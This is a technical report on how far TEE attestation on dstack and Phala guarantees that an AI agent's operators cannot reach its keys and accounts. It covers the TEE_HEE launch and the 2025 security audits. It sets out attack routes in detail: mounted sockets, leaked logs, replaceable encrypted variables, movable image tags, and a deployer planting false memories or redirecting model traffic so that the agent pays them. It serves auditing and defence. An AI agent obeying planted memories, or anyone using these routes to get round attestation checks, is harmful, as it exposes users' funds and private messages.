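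How much an admin interface exposes depends on what its container can reach. A container can normally access only its own files, but a compose file can mount others. Phala's example mounts the CVM's entire file system, as the Jupyter manifest in zkSecurity's audit did. A root user in a container with this mount can read the saved KMS keys without logging in to the CVM, so choosing the production image doesn't prevent this. Mounting the files read-only would prevent changes but not copying.

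A compose file can also mount the Docker socket, a special file through which programs on the same machine send commands to Docker. Anyone who can write to this socket can start a new container with full privileges and the whole file system mounted, which amounts to root access to the CVM. The new container would not appear in the manifest, and starting it would not change the compose hash.

The other important socket is `/var/run/dstack.sock`, through which dstack applications request keys and quotes. An agent often needs this socket, so mounting it is not suspicious in itself. But the KMS derives keys for the application as a whole, so a second container with the same mount can also request the agent's keys. Someone controlling that container could also request a genuine quote with their own public key in the report data, and a verifier would mistake their server for the agent.

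In the table below, an interface counts as operator access if the deployer, the host or someone acting for them can log in to it.

| What someone outside can reach | What they can do | Operator access? |
|---|---|---|
| A chat, status or attestation page | Send requests to the program | No, unless the program has a flaw or hidden commands |
| A terminal in a separate container with no mounts | Run commands in that container | Only if it can reach the agent's secrets or controls over the network |
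| A terminal in the agent's own container | Read the agent's files and settings | Yes |
| A terminal with the CVM's file system mounted | Read the saved keys and other files | Yes |
| A terminal with the Docker socket mounted | Start containers with full privileges | Yes |
| A terminal with the dstack socket mounted | Obtain the agent's keys and genuine quotes | Yes |

A login page in front of the terminal keeps strangers out, but it doesn't protect followers from a deployer who chose the password. A manifest that opens no ports doesn't rule out access by the deployer either, because a program in the CVM can connect outwards to the deployer's server and take commands over that connection. A follower would have to read the program's code to find out whether it does.

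## The first agent launched beyond its makers' reach, and its debug log, October 2024

TEE_HEE went live on 29 October 2024. Members of Nous Research, an AI company, and of Teleport, a project of the Ethereum research group Flashbots, had built it to run on a single Intel TDX machine with dstack. According to *TEE Meme Coin Community*, Phala's post about the launch, the agent started at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time and its makers announced it at 4:11. They didn't publish the code until 7:19, so for about three hours followers had no code to check the announcement against.

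Somebody had already created a cryptocurrency token named $TEE at 4:45, and its total value on paper soon reached $45 million. Phala denied that the agent or its makers were behind the token, and wrote that the attestation data made this easy to verify. That claim was too strong, because an attestation can help to show that the agent's own program did not create a token, but not what the agent's makers did on another computer.

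### How the program took over its accounts

The makers gave the program working logins, and it then had to lock the makers out. It began with email, because whoever controls the address linked to an X account can reset that account's password. The program ran a browser inside the CVM, prompted the makers for the address and password of a Cock.li email account, and checked that the account had no recovery options. It then replaced the password with a new one it had generated. The makers had picked Cock.li because it allows accounts with no recovery address and its password page is easy to script.

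Next, the program logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the account to the email address it now controlled. It removed any phone number, open sessions and connected apps, because an app the makers had authorised earlier could still hold an access token. Finally, the program obtained its own access token, with permission to read, post and send direct messages, and used it to post every 30 minutes. Nous Research preferred the token to the browser because it was simpler and less likely to set off X's checks for unusual activity.

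Immediately after resetting the X password, the program requested a quote with the account's name in the report data. Nous Research reasoned that such a quote could exist only once the agent had sole control of the account. But a program can put any name in the report data, so a follower has to read the code to learn that this one writes the name only after changing the password. If "immediately" is accurate, the program also requested the quote before closing the old sessions and disconnecting the apps, and a follower could confirm only from the code that it later did both.

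### What followers could check

The launch post advised readers to audit the source code and images and compare them with the quote. But it still had "TODO" in place of links to the attestation, the container image and the operating system image. The files did exist. The project's README, which the open-source index Ecosyste.ms has copied, links to the code, the container image and the attestation, and Phala linked to the operating system image.

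A follower who found the quote could still have compared the wrong register. Nous Research described MRTD as the hash of the entire virtual machine image and its runtime parameters, and did not mention the RTMRs. In dstack, MRTD covers only the virtual firmware, so a different agent that sent its password to its makers would have had the same MRTD if it ran on the same firmware.

Phala pointed readers to RTMR3, which in that early release recorded three events: hashes of the main file system, the Docker compose file, and a certificate. Replaying them gives the value in TEE_HEE's quote. In the same quote, RTMR1 and RTMR2 are all zeroes, so nothing had extended those registers. Phala wrote that RTMR0 to RTMR2 define the kernel and the start-up file system, but did not explain the zeroes. If that release left the kernel unmeasured, a dishonest host could have started a different kernel and had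 it record the three expected events.

| What a follower needed | Where it was | What limited the check |
|---|---|---|
| Quote | The project's GitHub repository | The launch post had no link at the point where it described the quote |
| Source code | GitHub, from 7:19 that evening | Linking the code to the container image meant rebuilding the image or trusting its makers |
| Container image | Docker Hub, identified by its hash | Followers had to inspect the finished image |
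| Operating system image | dstack's release 0.1.0 | Nobody could yet rebuild it exactly from source |
| Docker compose file | Withheld | It contained API keys |

The claim that the CVM had no root login and no SSH server concerned the operating system image. A follower could download and inspect that image, but could not yet confirm that it came from the published source. Nous Research had written that anyone could reproduce the measurement from the code on GitHub, but Phala conceded that the build was not fully reproducible at the time.

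Phala offered a zero-knowledge proof about the withheld compose file, which can show that a statement about a hidden file is true without revealing the file. The proof established that a file with the measured hash named the right container image. It hid the rest of the file, including the API keys, so it would have hidden a second container or an open port too. Phala also printed a short excerpt showing one container with one mounted socket, but the proof covered only the line that names the image.

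### The password release after seven days

The makers had also planned to end the agent's exclusive control of the account. Seven days after launch, the program would print the account credentials to its debug log. Nous Research said this would allow the account to be recovered or moved to a new AI owner. The plan mentions only the account credentials. According to the post, the wallet's private key never leaves the enclave.

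The makers released access deliberately and announced it in the launch post, whereas a misconfiguration normally gives someone access that the makers did not intend or did not disclose. The release was also part of the agent's program, so the measured hash of the compose file covered it through the image's own hash. Followers who read the post knew that the promise of exclusive control ran until 5 November.

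The makers also had a sensible reason for the release. The agent ran on one machine, and if that machine had failed and the password had been lost, nobody could have recovered the account. It therefore seems wrong to call the release a misconfiguration. The makers had made a limited promise, which they sometimes described as unlimited. In the project's README, Nous Research lists as a core requirement that the transfer of control to the AI be technically irreversible, but further down it lists a seven-day recovery period for administrators.

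The way the program was meant to release the password is harder to defend. Anyone who can read a log can see a plain-text password in it, and the first person to log in can change the password and lock out the others. The makers could have put an administrator's public key in the program and had it encrypt the credentials before printing them. Only the administrator could then have used the credentials, even if the log were public.

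The delay also depended on the CVM's clock. A virtual machine usually takes the date from its host when it starts, so if TEE_HEE's program relied on that date, the host could have triggered the release early. By 2025, dstack's manifest had a setting named `secure_time`, which suggests that its developers had considered this kind of problem.

Neither the README nor Phala's post records whether the program printed the credentials on 5 November, or what the administrators did next. The original quote can't settle either question, because a TDX quote carries no date and TEE_HEE's report data held an account name rather than a number that a verifier had just sent. The quote would verify the same way on the second day and on the twentieth. A follower should assume that the administrators could use the account from 5 November, unless the program reset the password again and produced a new quote.

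### How a printed line leaves the enclave

According to Nous Research, an administrator had no way to inspect the CVM. But the recovery plan required an administrator to read the debug log, so an administrator could at least see what the program printed there.

A program prints to two streams, standard output for ordinary messages and standard error for problems. In dstack, a printed line reaches the outside in four steps:

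1. The program prints the line inside its container.
2. Docker, running in the CVM, collects both streams and stores them as the container's log.
3. The guest agent, a dstack service in the CVM that also handles requests for keys and quotes, offers the log at a web address ending in `/logs/` and the container's name.
4. The gateway, or a port opened on the host, connects that address to the outside.

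dstack's README explains how a reader can request a particular period or keep the connection open and receive new lines as the program prints them. The same logs appear on a dashboard page that the CVM serves. Memory encryption doesn't protect them, because the guest agent runs inside the CVM and deliberately sends them out.

The manifest's `public_logs` setting controls this route. dstack copies the setting into the guest agent's configuration while the CVM is starting. The deployer can't turn the logs on later without changing the compose hash.

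Even with `public_logs` off, secrets can reach the host through the serial console. In the version that zkSecurity audited in 2025, the service that starts the containers also writes its own output to that console, which the host can read. The same service runs the pre-launch script with the decrypted environment variables loaded. If a developer adds the command `env` to the script to find out why a setting is missing, the command prints every variable with its value, and the host receives the list. According to *Public Logs*, a current page of Phala's cloud documentation, disabling the setting does not affect the virtual machine's serial log or QEMU's logs.

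| Route | What it carries | Who can read it | If `public_logs` is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest agent | Output of each container | Anyone whom the service lets open the log address | Closed |
| Serial console | Start-up messages and pre-launch script output | The host, and anyone to whom the host shows them | Still open |
| Log viewer in a container | Output of each container | Anyone with the viewer's password | Still open |
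| Forwarding to an outside service | Whatever the deployer chooses to send | Whoever controls that service | Still open |

### How keys get into the output

TEE_HEE's makers meant to print a password, but most secrets get into logs by accident. A developer whose agent fails to log in may add a line like this one to check what the program is sending:

`print("logging in with", username, password)`

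The line is harmless on a laptop with a test account, but if it stays in the program, it prints the real password inside the enclave, even one the enclave generated so that no human would see it. Browser automation software adds a similar risk because, with detailed logging on, it may record the text it types into a login form.

Error messages can leak secrets that nobody chose to print. Some web services accept an API key in the address, as in `https://api.example.com/data?key=abc123`. When such a request fails, many programming libraries include the full address in the error, so the key ends up in the log. A crash handler that prints all the program's settings for diagnosis can expose more secrets, because those settings often include every environment variable. If an agent's developer also logs each prompt and reply, any key in a prompt will be logged too.

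A host can try to provoke such an error. zkSecurity found that the host could replace one of dstack's start-up configuration files with a symbolic link (a pointer to another file) to the special file through which Linux exposes the kernel's memory. The CVM would follow the link and copy its own memory instead of the configuration. Start-up would then probably fail, and the error message could include some of the copied bytes. The CVM had not yet received its keys, so the exposed memory would have held less valuable secrets, such as the system's starting randomness. Phala fixed the flaw.

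Closing the log afterwards does not make a leaked secret safe. The program can replace a password from inside the enclave, but a wallet's private key is permanent, so the program would have to create a new wallet and move the funds before someone else took them. The attestation shows none of this, so someone has to read the program to find the line that prints the key.

### The default setting, 2025 to 2026

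zkSecurity reported in 2025 that dstack exposed the standard output and standard error of every container to the host by default. The auditors rated the finding low, but they argued that it undermined the confidentiality people expect from an enclave. They recommended turning the feature off by default and warning users about it. They also suggested that Phala consider removing it altogether, so that developers would have to choose what to reveal and filter it first. Phala acknowledged the issue and planned to disable container logs by default in production images.

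Phala's cloud service still had public logs on by default a year later. In May 2026, *Provision DStack app*, Phala's reference page for the request that prepares a new CVM, gave `public_logs` a default of true. Phala's reply to the auditors concerned production images and this is a setting in its cloud service, so the company may have kept to its plan elsewhere. The same page gives a riskier default for the operating system. The service chooses a development image unless the request or the image's name indicates otherwise.

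Developers who start from sample code may get the same log setting. The manifest in dstack's attestation example, which teaches developers how to verify an application, sets `public_logs` to true. Edgeless Systems' software for running containers in enclaves also leaves container logs visible to the host by default, so that the usual Kubernetes debugging commands work.

Phala has since narrowed who can read public logs. In an FAQ that was online by March 2025, Phala warned that anyone with the address of a public log could read it, and that people could work out the address from an identifier in the CVM's public endpoints. By November 2026, Phala gave log addresses only to members of the customer's workspace. Each address contains a signature and expires after five minutes, but anyone who obtains it before then can use it. The service checks the expiry only when someone opens the log, and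 an open connection can then run for up to an hour.

This keeps strangers out, but an agent's followers mainly need protection from the deployer, who is normally a member of the workspace. With `public_logs` on, the deployer can read everything the agent prints. Turning it off blocks the deployer's access to container logs, and requests for them through Phala's tools return an error.

For deployers who turn the setting off but still need logs, Phala's *Private log viewer* recommends Dozzle, a program that runs in its own container and shows the other containers' logs on a password-protected page. The deployer knows the password, so it gives followers no protection from the deployer. The recommended configuration also mounts the Docker socket in Dozzle's container, which gives Dozzle root access to the CVM. It requests whichever version of Dozzle is the latest, so the program with that access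 can change while the compose hash stays the same.

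## Secrets supplied through environment variables and compose files, from late 2024

TEE_HEE's makers wrote custom code so that the program could lock them out of its accounts. The agent frameworks that followed made deployment easier by letting developers take an agent that already ran on a laptop and launch it in a CVM with the same keys. dstack still advertises this convenience in its README, telling developers to bring their compose file as it is, with no code changes.

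Ordinary Docker deployments usually pass secrets as environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. The developer keeps the values in a text file named `.env`, separate from the source code, and Docker fills them in at launch. This hides the secrets from people who read the code but not from the developer, who normally owns the accounts and is entitled to know the passwords. If the developer moves such a deployment into an enclave unchanged, the cloud company can no longer read the secrets, but the developer still has the `.env` file.

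### The elizaOS TEE plugin

elizaOS is an open-source framework for building AI agents. elizaOS's *Eliza in TEE*, a guide whose sample quote dates from 7 December 2024, shows how to run an agent on dstack with a plugin that derives wallet keys and requests quotes. The guide's compose file takes ten values from the deployer: API keys for a language model service, a speech generator and two suppliers of cryptocurrency data, four credentials for X, a server address, and a "wallet salt".

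Two of the X credentials identify an app registered with X, and the other two authorise that app to act for one account. In the guide, the deployer enters the secret values in the cloud service's dashboard, so they do not appear in the compose file. The plugin's README gives a command that does the same from a terminal, using the compose file and the deployer's `.env` file.

The wallet salt, a string of 8 to 128 characters that the deployer makes up, is harder to classify. Phala's *Create crypto wallet* explains that dstack derives a wallet key from the application's root key and an identifier, and that the same identifier always gives the same key. In sample code for the plugin's Python version, elizaOS passes the salt as the identifier, along with the name of the blockchain.

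Someone who knows the salt, whether the deployer or a person who finds it in a leaked `.env` file, can't compute the wallet key, because the root key comes from the KMS and stays inside the enclave. But a second container with the dstack socket mounted could use the salt to request the agent's wallet key. The deployer can also switch the agent to another wallet by changing the salt, which doesn't change the compose hash because the compose file contains only the salt's name. The agent then starts with an empty wallet and can't reach its old funds until someone restores the old salt.

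*TEE Integration*, a later elizaOS guide, states that nobody can extract the derived keys from the enclave and that they are tied to one enclave instance. The first claim depends on the agent's code keeping the private key secret, because the plugin passes the key to the agent's program, which could print it. The second doesn't fit dstack's design. Zhou and colleagues deliberately separated keys from individual machines so that an authorised copy of the application can recover its data on different hardware.

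The plugin's mode setting determines whether there is an enclave at all.

| Mode | Where the plugin gets keys and quotes | Intended use | Does the quote verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCAL | A simulator at `localhost:8090` | Development on Mac or Windows | No |
| DOCKER | A simulator at `host.docker.internal:8090` | Development on Linux, integration tests | No |
| PRODUCTION | dstack, in a real CVM | Live agents | Yes, on a genuine machine |

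The simulator is an ordinary program on the developer's computer, so the developer can read any key it produces. An agent connected to it can still report a wallet address and produce something that looks like a quote. The later guide also describes a status page for agents. Its sample reply contains only "active", a statement that the TEE is enabled, and the vendor's name. The reply is unsigned and does not give the mode, so a follower needs a quote that passes verification.

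The mode is an environment variable. The 2024 guide writes `TEE_MODE=PRODUCTION` in the compose file, so the compose hash covers it. If the compose file took the mode from the deployer's variables, the deployer could change it without changing the hash.

### A secret in the compose file

A compose file can give a container its API key in two ways:

```
- MODEL_API_KEY=abc123
- MODEL_API_KEY=${MODEL_API_KEY}
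```

The first line puts the key itself in the manifest, so anyone who gets the manifest gets the key. That includes the host, because dstack keeps the manifest unencrypted in a folder there. Phala's *Environment Variables* tells developers never to put a key in the manifest this way.

A deployer who has put a secret in the manifest must either publish the secret or withhold the manifest, as TEE_HEE's makers did. Withholding the manifest may not protect a weak password, because the event log contains the compose hash. Someone who knows the rest of the manifest can insert likely passwords and hash the file until the result matches. A long random API key is safe from such guessing.

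The second line puts only the variable's name in the manifest, and dstack fills in the value inside the CVM, so the compose hash covers the name but not the value. A deployer can replace a leaked key without needing approval for a new version of the agent, but followers can't tell that the value has changed.

EigenCloud's service for hosting applications in enclaves has a similar encrypted `.env` file. EigenCloud's *Configure environment variables* warns that any variable set in the container image or launch settings appears in the attestation token. Every verifier therefore receives any password a developer puts there.

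### How dstack encrypts a variable

The host has to store the deployer's variables until the CVM starts, so dstack encrypts them first. zkSecurity describes the process, which has eight steps:

1. The deployer's client program sends the application's identifier to the KMS. The KMS returns the application's public encryption key, with a signature.
2. The client checks the signature to confirm that the key came from a KMS it trusts.
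3. The client puts all the variables into one piece of text, in JSON format, and generates a temporary X25519 key pair.
4. It combines the temporary private key with the application's public key to get a 32-byte shared secret, and uses that secret to encrypt the text with AES-GCM.
5. It sends the result to the host, which stores it in a file named `.encrypted-env`.
6. When the CVM starts and requests its keys, the KMS sends it `env_crypt_key`, the private key that matches the public key from the first step.
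7. The CVM combines `env_crypt_key` with the temporary public key, gets the same shared secret, and decrypts the text.
8. It discards every variable whose name is not on the manifest's `allowed_envs` list, checks the format of the remaining values, and loads them before it starts the containers.

The file on the host has three parts, where IV is a random number that AES-GCM needs for each encryption:

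`temporary public key || IV || ciphertext`

X25519 lets the client and the CVM compute the same secret without sending it. Each private key is a secret number, and its public key is a fixed point *G* on an elliptic curve multiplied by that number. If the client's number is *a* and the CVM's is *b*, the public keys are *aG* and *bG*. The client computes *a*(*bG*) and the CVM computes *b*(*aG*), both of which equal *abG*. The host can see *aG* and *bG*, but nobody knows a feasible way to compute *abG* from those two points alone.

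The signature check in the second step is easy to overlook. If a client skipped it, a dishonest host able to intercept the request could reply with its own public key. The host could then decrypt and read the variables, then re-encrypt them with the application's real key. The agent would start normally, and the deployer would have no reason to suspect anything.

With the check in place, the encryption hides the values from the host, the cloud company and anyone who reads the manifest, but not from software inside the CVM. The CVM writes the decrypted values to a file, which any container with the whole file system mounted can read. The encryption also does not establish who chose the values. Anyone can obtain the application's public key, so a malicious host can encrypt replacements for the deployer's variables.

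Whoever controls the KMS could also decrypt the variables. According to EigenCloud's *Security and Trust Model*, EigenLabs has access to the KMS keys during the service's "Mainnet Alpha" phase and could theoretically decrypt customers' environment variables. dstack runs its KMS in its own enclave to prevent this, although Phala lists the KMS root key as a single point of trust.

The encryption doesn't protect followers from the deployer, who entered the secrets. The deployer also has a reason to keep copies, because Phala's tools can't update one variable without replacing the whole set. To change a model API key, for example, the deployer must also re-enter the database password and the social media token. Deployers who use Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud machines from a configuration file, may keep a copy unintentionally, because Terraform's state file stores the values in plain text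 by default.

Published threat models for dstack tend to omit the developer who changes nothing and logs in with a password they already had. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a walkthrough on Flashbots' forum, lists attacks that developers and administrators might attempt, including falsified container images, unauthorised updates and tampering with the operating system, but it does not include this one.

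### What `allowed_envs` controls

The `allowed_envs` list is part of the manifest, so the compose hash covers it. It limits which variables anyone can set from outside, whether the deployer or a host that has replaced the encrypted file. With `"allowed_envs": ["API_KEY"]`, they can change the API key but no other variable.

The limit matters because some variables change how Linux behaves. `LD_PRELOAD` makes programs load extra code before their own, `PATH` determines where the system looks for commands, and `BASH_ENV` can make the shell run other commands before a script. dstack loads the permitted variables before it runs its own start-up script, so a deployer who listed one of these names might be able to interfere with the start-up. zkSecurity advises followers to be suspicious if the list includes any of them, or any name that begins with `DOCKER_` or `COMPOSE_`.

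By default, Phala's cloud service attaches a pre-launch script to each CVM. The script accepts a root password or SSH keys as encrypted variables named `DSTACK_ROOT_PASSWORD`, `DSTACK_ROOT_PUBLIC_KEY` and `DSTACK_AUTHORIZED_KEYS`. It removes these variables before the containers start, so the agent's program never receives them. On a production image with no login service, the credentials should be unusable. If the manifest also installs an SSH server, a follower who finds one of these names on the list should assume that the deployer can log in as root.

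The list restricts only which variables a deployer may set, not the values they give them. A deployer who may set `DATABASE_URL` can point the agent at a different database, and one who may set the model service's address can send the agent's prompts through their own server and write the replies. A name can also be misleading, because Phala lets a deployer give a secret any name and connect it to the program's variable in the compose file. A wallet key could arrive as `SETTING_7`, so a follower has to trace each name through the compose file, and sometimes into the program's code, to learn what it is used for.

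### An agent with one secret of its own

Suppose an agent runs on dstack's production image with debug mode off, container logs closed and no admin interface. The agent derives its wallet key inside the enclave. The deployer has supplied a model API key, the password to a database on an outside server, and an access token for a social media account. Every measurement matches, and the manifest is public.

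| Secret | What the deployer can read | Whom the deployer can deceive | What the deployer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Usage, and any prompts and replies the provider shows to account holders | The model provider | Spend the credit or cancel the key |
| Database password | Stored conversations and memories | The agent | Add, edit or delete memories |
| Social media token | Private messages, if the token permits | The followers | Publish or delete posts |
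| Wallet key, derived inside | Only what the blockchain already makes public | Nobody | Nothing directly |

The deployer can't sign a transaction, so the claim that nobody else holds the wallet key is true. But the other credentials give the deployer two ways to divert money without changing anything in the attestation. The deployer could add a false memory to the database, for example that the agent owes somebody a payment, and an agent that trusted the memory might send the money. The deployer could also post from the agent's account that it has moved to a new wallet, and followers who believed the post would send their money to the deployer.

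The database password would be much less useful if the database ran inside the CVM with no open port, because the deployer could not connect to it. The social media token would still work from anywhere, because the social network runs on a third party's servers.

A deployer who created the social media account probably has its password and controls its recovery address. Replacing the token alone would not lock them out, so TEE_HEE's program also reset the passwords.

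### Why deployers supply secrets

Some secrets have to come from a person. A model provider issues an API key to a customer who has accepted its terms and given it a payment card, and an agent usually can't do either. Other secrets are needed before the agent can run. If the agent's container image is in a private registry, the CVM needs the registry's password to download it, and Phala's script stops the start-up if the login fails. The agent can't generate that password because its program isn't on the machine yet.

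When a company rents a CVM to process its own data, it is also fine for the deployer to know the secrets, because encrypted variables still hide them from the cloud provider. elizaOS itself says most agents don't need an enclave. A supplied secret becomes a fault only when someone tells followers that no human has access to what the secret controls.

### Replacing and limiting supplied secrets

Where a service allows it, the agent can use the supplied credential once, obtain a new one inside the enclave, and cancel the original. Slack, for example, supports tokens that expire and renew automatically, and lets a token be revoked immediately. The agent must save the new credential on its encrypted disk and use it from then on, because dstack will supply the old one again at every restart. Replacing the credential doesn't protect the account if the deployer administers it and can issue another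 token.

Phala advises rotating secrets by redeploying with new values. This is the right response when a stranger has stolen a key, but it doesn't protect followers from the deployer, who also enters the replacement.

On EigenCloud, the KMS generates the secret phrase behind an application's wallet and overwrites any phrase the developer has left in the `MNEMONIC` variable, so a developer can't mistakenly supply one there that may later need replacing. EigenCloud's *Keys overview* adds that the phrase is only as safe as the application that receives it.

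Credentials that the deployer must keep can have narrower permissions. A social media token might allow posting but not reading private messages, and a database account might add records but not edit old ones. Slack also lets developers restrict a token to up to ten IP addresses or ranges. The deployer then couldn't use the token from a laptop at any other address, unless they also controlled the list.

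Wallet limits reduce how much a deceived agent can lose. MetaMask's *Design server wallets* recommends that the enclave enforce a maximum value per transaction and per day, a list of permitted contracts and tokens, and a cap on how often the agent can pay. These limits have to be in the measured code or the manifest. If the daily maximum is an environment variable on the `allowed_envs` list, the deployer can raise it.

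If the deployer still holds a secret, the remedy is to disclose that fact. The published manifest already lists the variables' names, and the deployer can add who holds each secret, what it permits, and whether the agent has replaced it. In the example above, an accurate notice would state that the deployer can post from the account and edit the agent's memory but can't sign for the agent's wallet. It should also say that followers should take the wallet's address from the report data of a quote, never from a post.

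## Settings and code that escaped measurement: the audits of 2025

Two audits in 2025 dealt with a weakness that let an operator with no copy of a secret get one by changing what the program did. This is less obvious than the case of a deployer who supplies an agent's password and so has a copy from the start. One audit examined dstack, and the other the CVMs that process WhatsApp messages for Meta's AI features. Both systems produced accurate attestations. The weakness came from settings and code that the CVM loaded without measuring them, or from measurements that were never compared with a policy.

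### Scope and method of the two audits

zkSecurity assigned two consultants to dstack from 26 May to 13 June 2025. They first worked out which parties dstack trusted and how software inside the CVM communicated with the outside. They then studied the operating system images, the start-up process and what a malicious host could do. The audit covered the tools that set up a CVM and the service that handles its requests for keys and quotes. The KMS and the dcap-qvl library were mostly outside its scope, and the auditors recommended a separate audit of each.

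The auditors reported 14 findings and rated one high, seven medium, four low and two informational. The findings included the narrow debug check, the leftover login tools and the exposed logs.

The high-severity finding was that dstack used a build of its virtual firmware that trusts the host. The firmware project offers two builds for TDX. According to its documentation, one trusts the host's virtual machine software, and the other treats it as a possible attacker. MRTD held the right hash for the build dstack used, so someone checking the deployment could have rebuilt the firmware and matched the register without learning that its developers did not intend it to resist the host. Phala switched to the other build.

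The WhatsApp audit was larger. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 engineer-weeks of work by six consultants from the security company Trail of Bits in February 2025. The consultants spent two of those weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. Meta gave them the source code and access to deployed machines. They started CVMs with altered host software and altered start-up files to see what the CVMs would accept, and sent automatically generated data to the interfaces between host and CVM. They did not attempt physical attacks.

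The final report, dated 26 August 2025, lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. By then Meta had resolved 16 and partly resolved four, including two of the high-severity ones. The eight still open were all of low or informational severity.

### How tampering exposes secrets

Memory encryption keeps the host from reading a secret, but the agent's program has to read the secret to use it. Anyone who can add code to the program can make it send the secret out.

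An operator who can change the address of the agent's database or model service can redirect the agent's data to their own server without adding code. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the program encrypts the data for whichever server is listed in its settings.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (April 2026) concludes from this that an enclave's developers must either include a piece of data in the measured boot process or treat it as potentially hostile.

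### Encrypted variables that a host could replace

zkSecurity found that a host could replace the deployer's encrypted environment file with its own, because the key used to encrypt it is public. The CVM would load the new file without any change to the compose hash. The auditors rated the finding medium and noted that the harm depends on what the application does with the values.

Besides the `allowed_envs` list, the encryption also limits the host. The client encrypts all the variables together, so a host that can't read the file can't change one value and keep the rest. To redirect an agent's database connection, for example, the host would also have to replace the model API key without knowing the real one.

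These limits give less protection to information that the agent creates or receives later. Suppose the only permitted variable is `API_KEY`, as in the auditors' sample manifest, and it holds a key for a model provider. A host could substitute a key from its own account with the same provider. The agent would work normally, but if the provider shows prompts to account holders, the host could read the agent's prompts, which might include users' private messages.

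zkSecurity recommended having the deployer sign the encrypted file, so that the CVM could reject a file from anyone else. Alternatively, each application could check the values itself. An agent that uses only one model provider, for instance, could have the provider's address written into its code and ignore any other.

Phala added a security guide to its documentation and planned two other protections, built-in authentication and a mechanism called `LAUNCH_TOKEN`. A launch token can serve as a password for the encrypted file. The deployer puts a long random value among the file's variables and its hash in the manifest. At start-up, the CVM hashes the decrypted value and stops if the result doesn't match. The host can't read the token, so it can't forge a file that contains it. The host could still put back an older file that the deployer had encrypted with the same token, which would restore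 any outdated settings. Phala's list of cloud API requests now includes one that clears an application's launch token, which suggests the company has carried out at least part of the plan.

Signatures and launch tokens protect the deployer from the host, but followers must still trust the deployer, who can produce a valid file at any time.

### Configuration files left out of RTMR3

The host could also change two unencrypted files, `.sys-config.json` and `.user-config`, without affecting RTMR3. zkSecurity rated this finding low, and Phala argued that the files did not need measuring.

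That argument is reasonable for a setting that the CVM can check in some other way. The system settings in `.sys-config.json` are mostly server addresses. The host carries the CVM's network traffic, so it could redirect a connection even if RTMR3 covered the address. The CVM therefore has to check who answers or what it receives.

| System setting | What the CVM gets there | Risk if the host changes it | What would make the change harmless |
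|---|---|---|---|
| KMS addresses | Its keys | The host may know the keys | The CVM accepts keys only from a KMS that followers can identify |
| Gateway addresses | Connections from the internet | Another gateway carries the traffic | Encryption that ends inside the CVM |
| PCCS address | Intel's certificates and security data | Outdated data, or none | Intel's signatures and expiry dates |
| Docker registry | Container images | A different program | A hash of each image in the manifest |

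The PCCS is a server that keeps copies of the data needed to verify quotes. Phala disclosed in February 2026 that its default configuration had skipped the check of the PCCS's TLS certificate. Skipping the check was meant as a convenience for local development. Phala turned the check on by default.

The case for leaving `.user-config` unmeasured is weaker. dstack copies this optional file into the CVM for the application to read. The file might contain a colour scheme or the address to which an agent sends its backups. dstack doesn't interpret the contents, so the application's developer has to treat them as possibly coming from an attacker. The simplest precaution is to put any setting that affects secrets in the manifest.

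### Container images named by a changeable tag

A compose file can name a container image by a tag or by a digest:

```
image: example/agent:latest
image: example/agent@sha256:<64 hexadecimal digits>
```

dstack measured the text of the compose file but not the images that Docker then downloaded. The file could identify an image by its digest, which is a hash of that particular image, or by a tag, which is a label that whoever controls the image's registry account can move to another image. If the file used a tag, the deployer could upload a different program under the same tag, and the CVM would run it after a later restart. The compose hash would still match, so the KMS would release the same keys to the new program, which could send them to the deployer.

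zkSecurity rated this finding medium. For an agent's followers, it was probably the most serious of the dstack findings, because it required no hostile host and no special skill. The deployer needed only the registry access that they already used to publish the agent.

The auditors also warned that a host that could replace the encrypted variables might change which private registry account the images came from, because the CVM's login for the registry can arrive as one of those variables.

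Digests are easy to leave out. The notebook manifest in the audit names its image with neither a tag nor a digest, so Docker defaults to `latest`. zkSecurity's preferred fix was to measure the images' digests. As a quicker defence, it suggested that dstack start only containers whose images the compose file identifies by digest. Phala instead agreed to require digests for production in its documentation and official examples.

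A requirement in the documentation doesn't stop a deployer from using a tag. Even Phala's sample compose files use `latest`, although its *Configuration Reference* recommends SHA-256 digests.

A digest also doesn't cover software that the CVM downloads separately from its images. According to Phala's *Set secure environment variables*, the default pre-launch script on Phala's cloud service installs Amazon's command-line tool if the deployer has supplied a login for Amazon's container registry. The digest doesn't cover plugins that a program downloads when it starts either, unless the program checks each one against a hash in its own code.

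### A measured script and a KMS without a policy

The compose hash covers the pre-launch script, but zkSecurity found that the KMS dstack's README told developers to set up for testing released an application's keys without checking that hash. This KMS had no policy on updates, and it tied the keys to an identifier that stayed the same when the manifest changed.

By default, dstack derives an application's identifier from the hash of its first manifest and keeps it through later updates, so that a new version can open the old version's encrypted disk. This is safe only if someone approves each new version. With the test KMS, a host could launch a version with an altered pre-launch script, and that version would receive the original agent's keys. The script runs as root, so it could read the keys and disclose them.

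The altered version's quote would have contained a different compose hash, but followers might never have seen it, because the host had no reason to show it to them. Meanwhile, the original agent could have kept running with a valid attestation. Only the KMS was certain to interact with the altered version before it got the keys, and the KMS did not check the hash.

zkSecurity rated the finding medium. It advised Phala to require a policy in the default set-up or give clear guidance on one, and to consider restricting what a pre-launch script could do. Phala expanded the documentation. A KMS that accepts every version is convenient for testing with dummy secrets. The danger is that a developer follows the README, gets a working agent, and later puts real money in its wallet without changing the KMS.

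Phala's summary of the results, *Security audit*, lists code fixes for the firmware, the login tools and the flaw with symbolic links. Phala initially addressed the replaceable variables, the unmeasured files, the image tags and the test KMS through documentation. Developers therefore had to avoid these faults themselves, and followers had to check whether they had done so.

Phala moved towards stricter defaults after Rahul Saxena, a security researcher at Bluethroat Labs, reported problems in dstack's verification software in January 2026. For example, Phala's verifier had reported whether a machine's security patches were current but left it to each application whether to reject machines with outdated or revoked versions. The verifier now rejects them by default.

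### Environment files in WhatsApp's CVMs

WhatsApp normally encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. To summarise messages with a large AI model, the user's phone has to send them to a server that can decrypt them. Meta both deploys and hosts the CVMs that do this work, and WhatsApp's users are in much the same position as an agent's followers.

Hess and colleagues found that the host gave each CVM a disk image containing settings and certificates, among other files. Before the main program started, the CVM copied specified files from this disk. The launch measurement did not cover these files, and the CVM did not validate the disk's contents. One of the files set the environment variables for a service that carried monitoring data out of the CVM.

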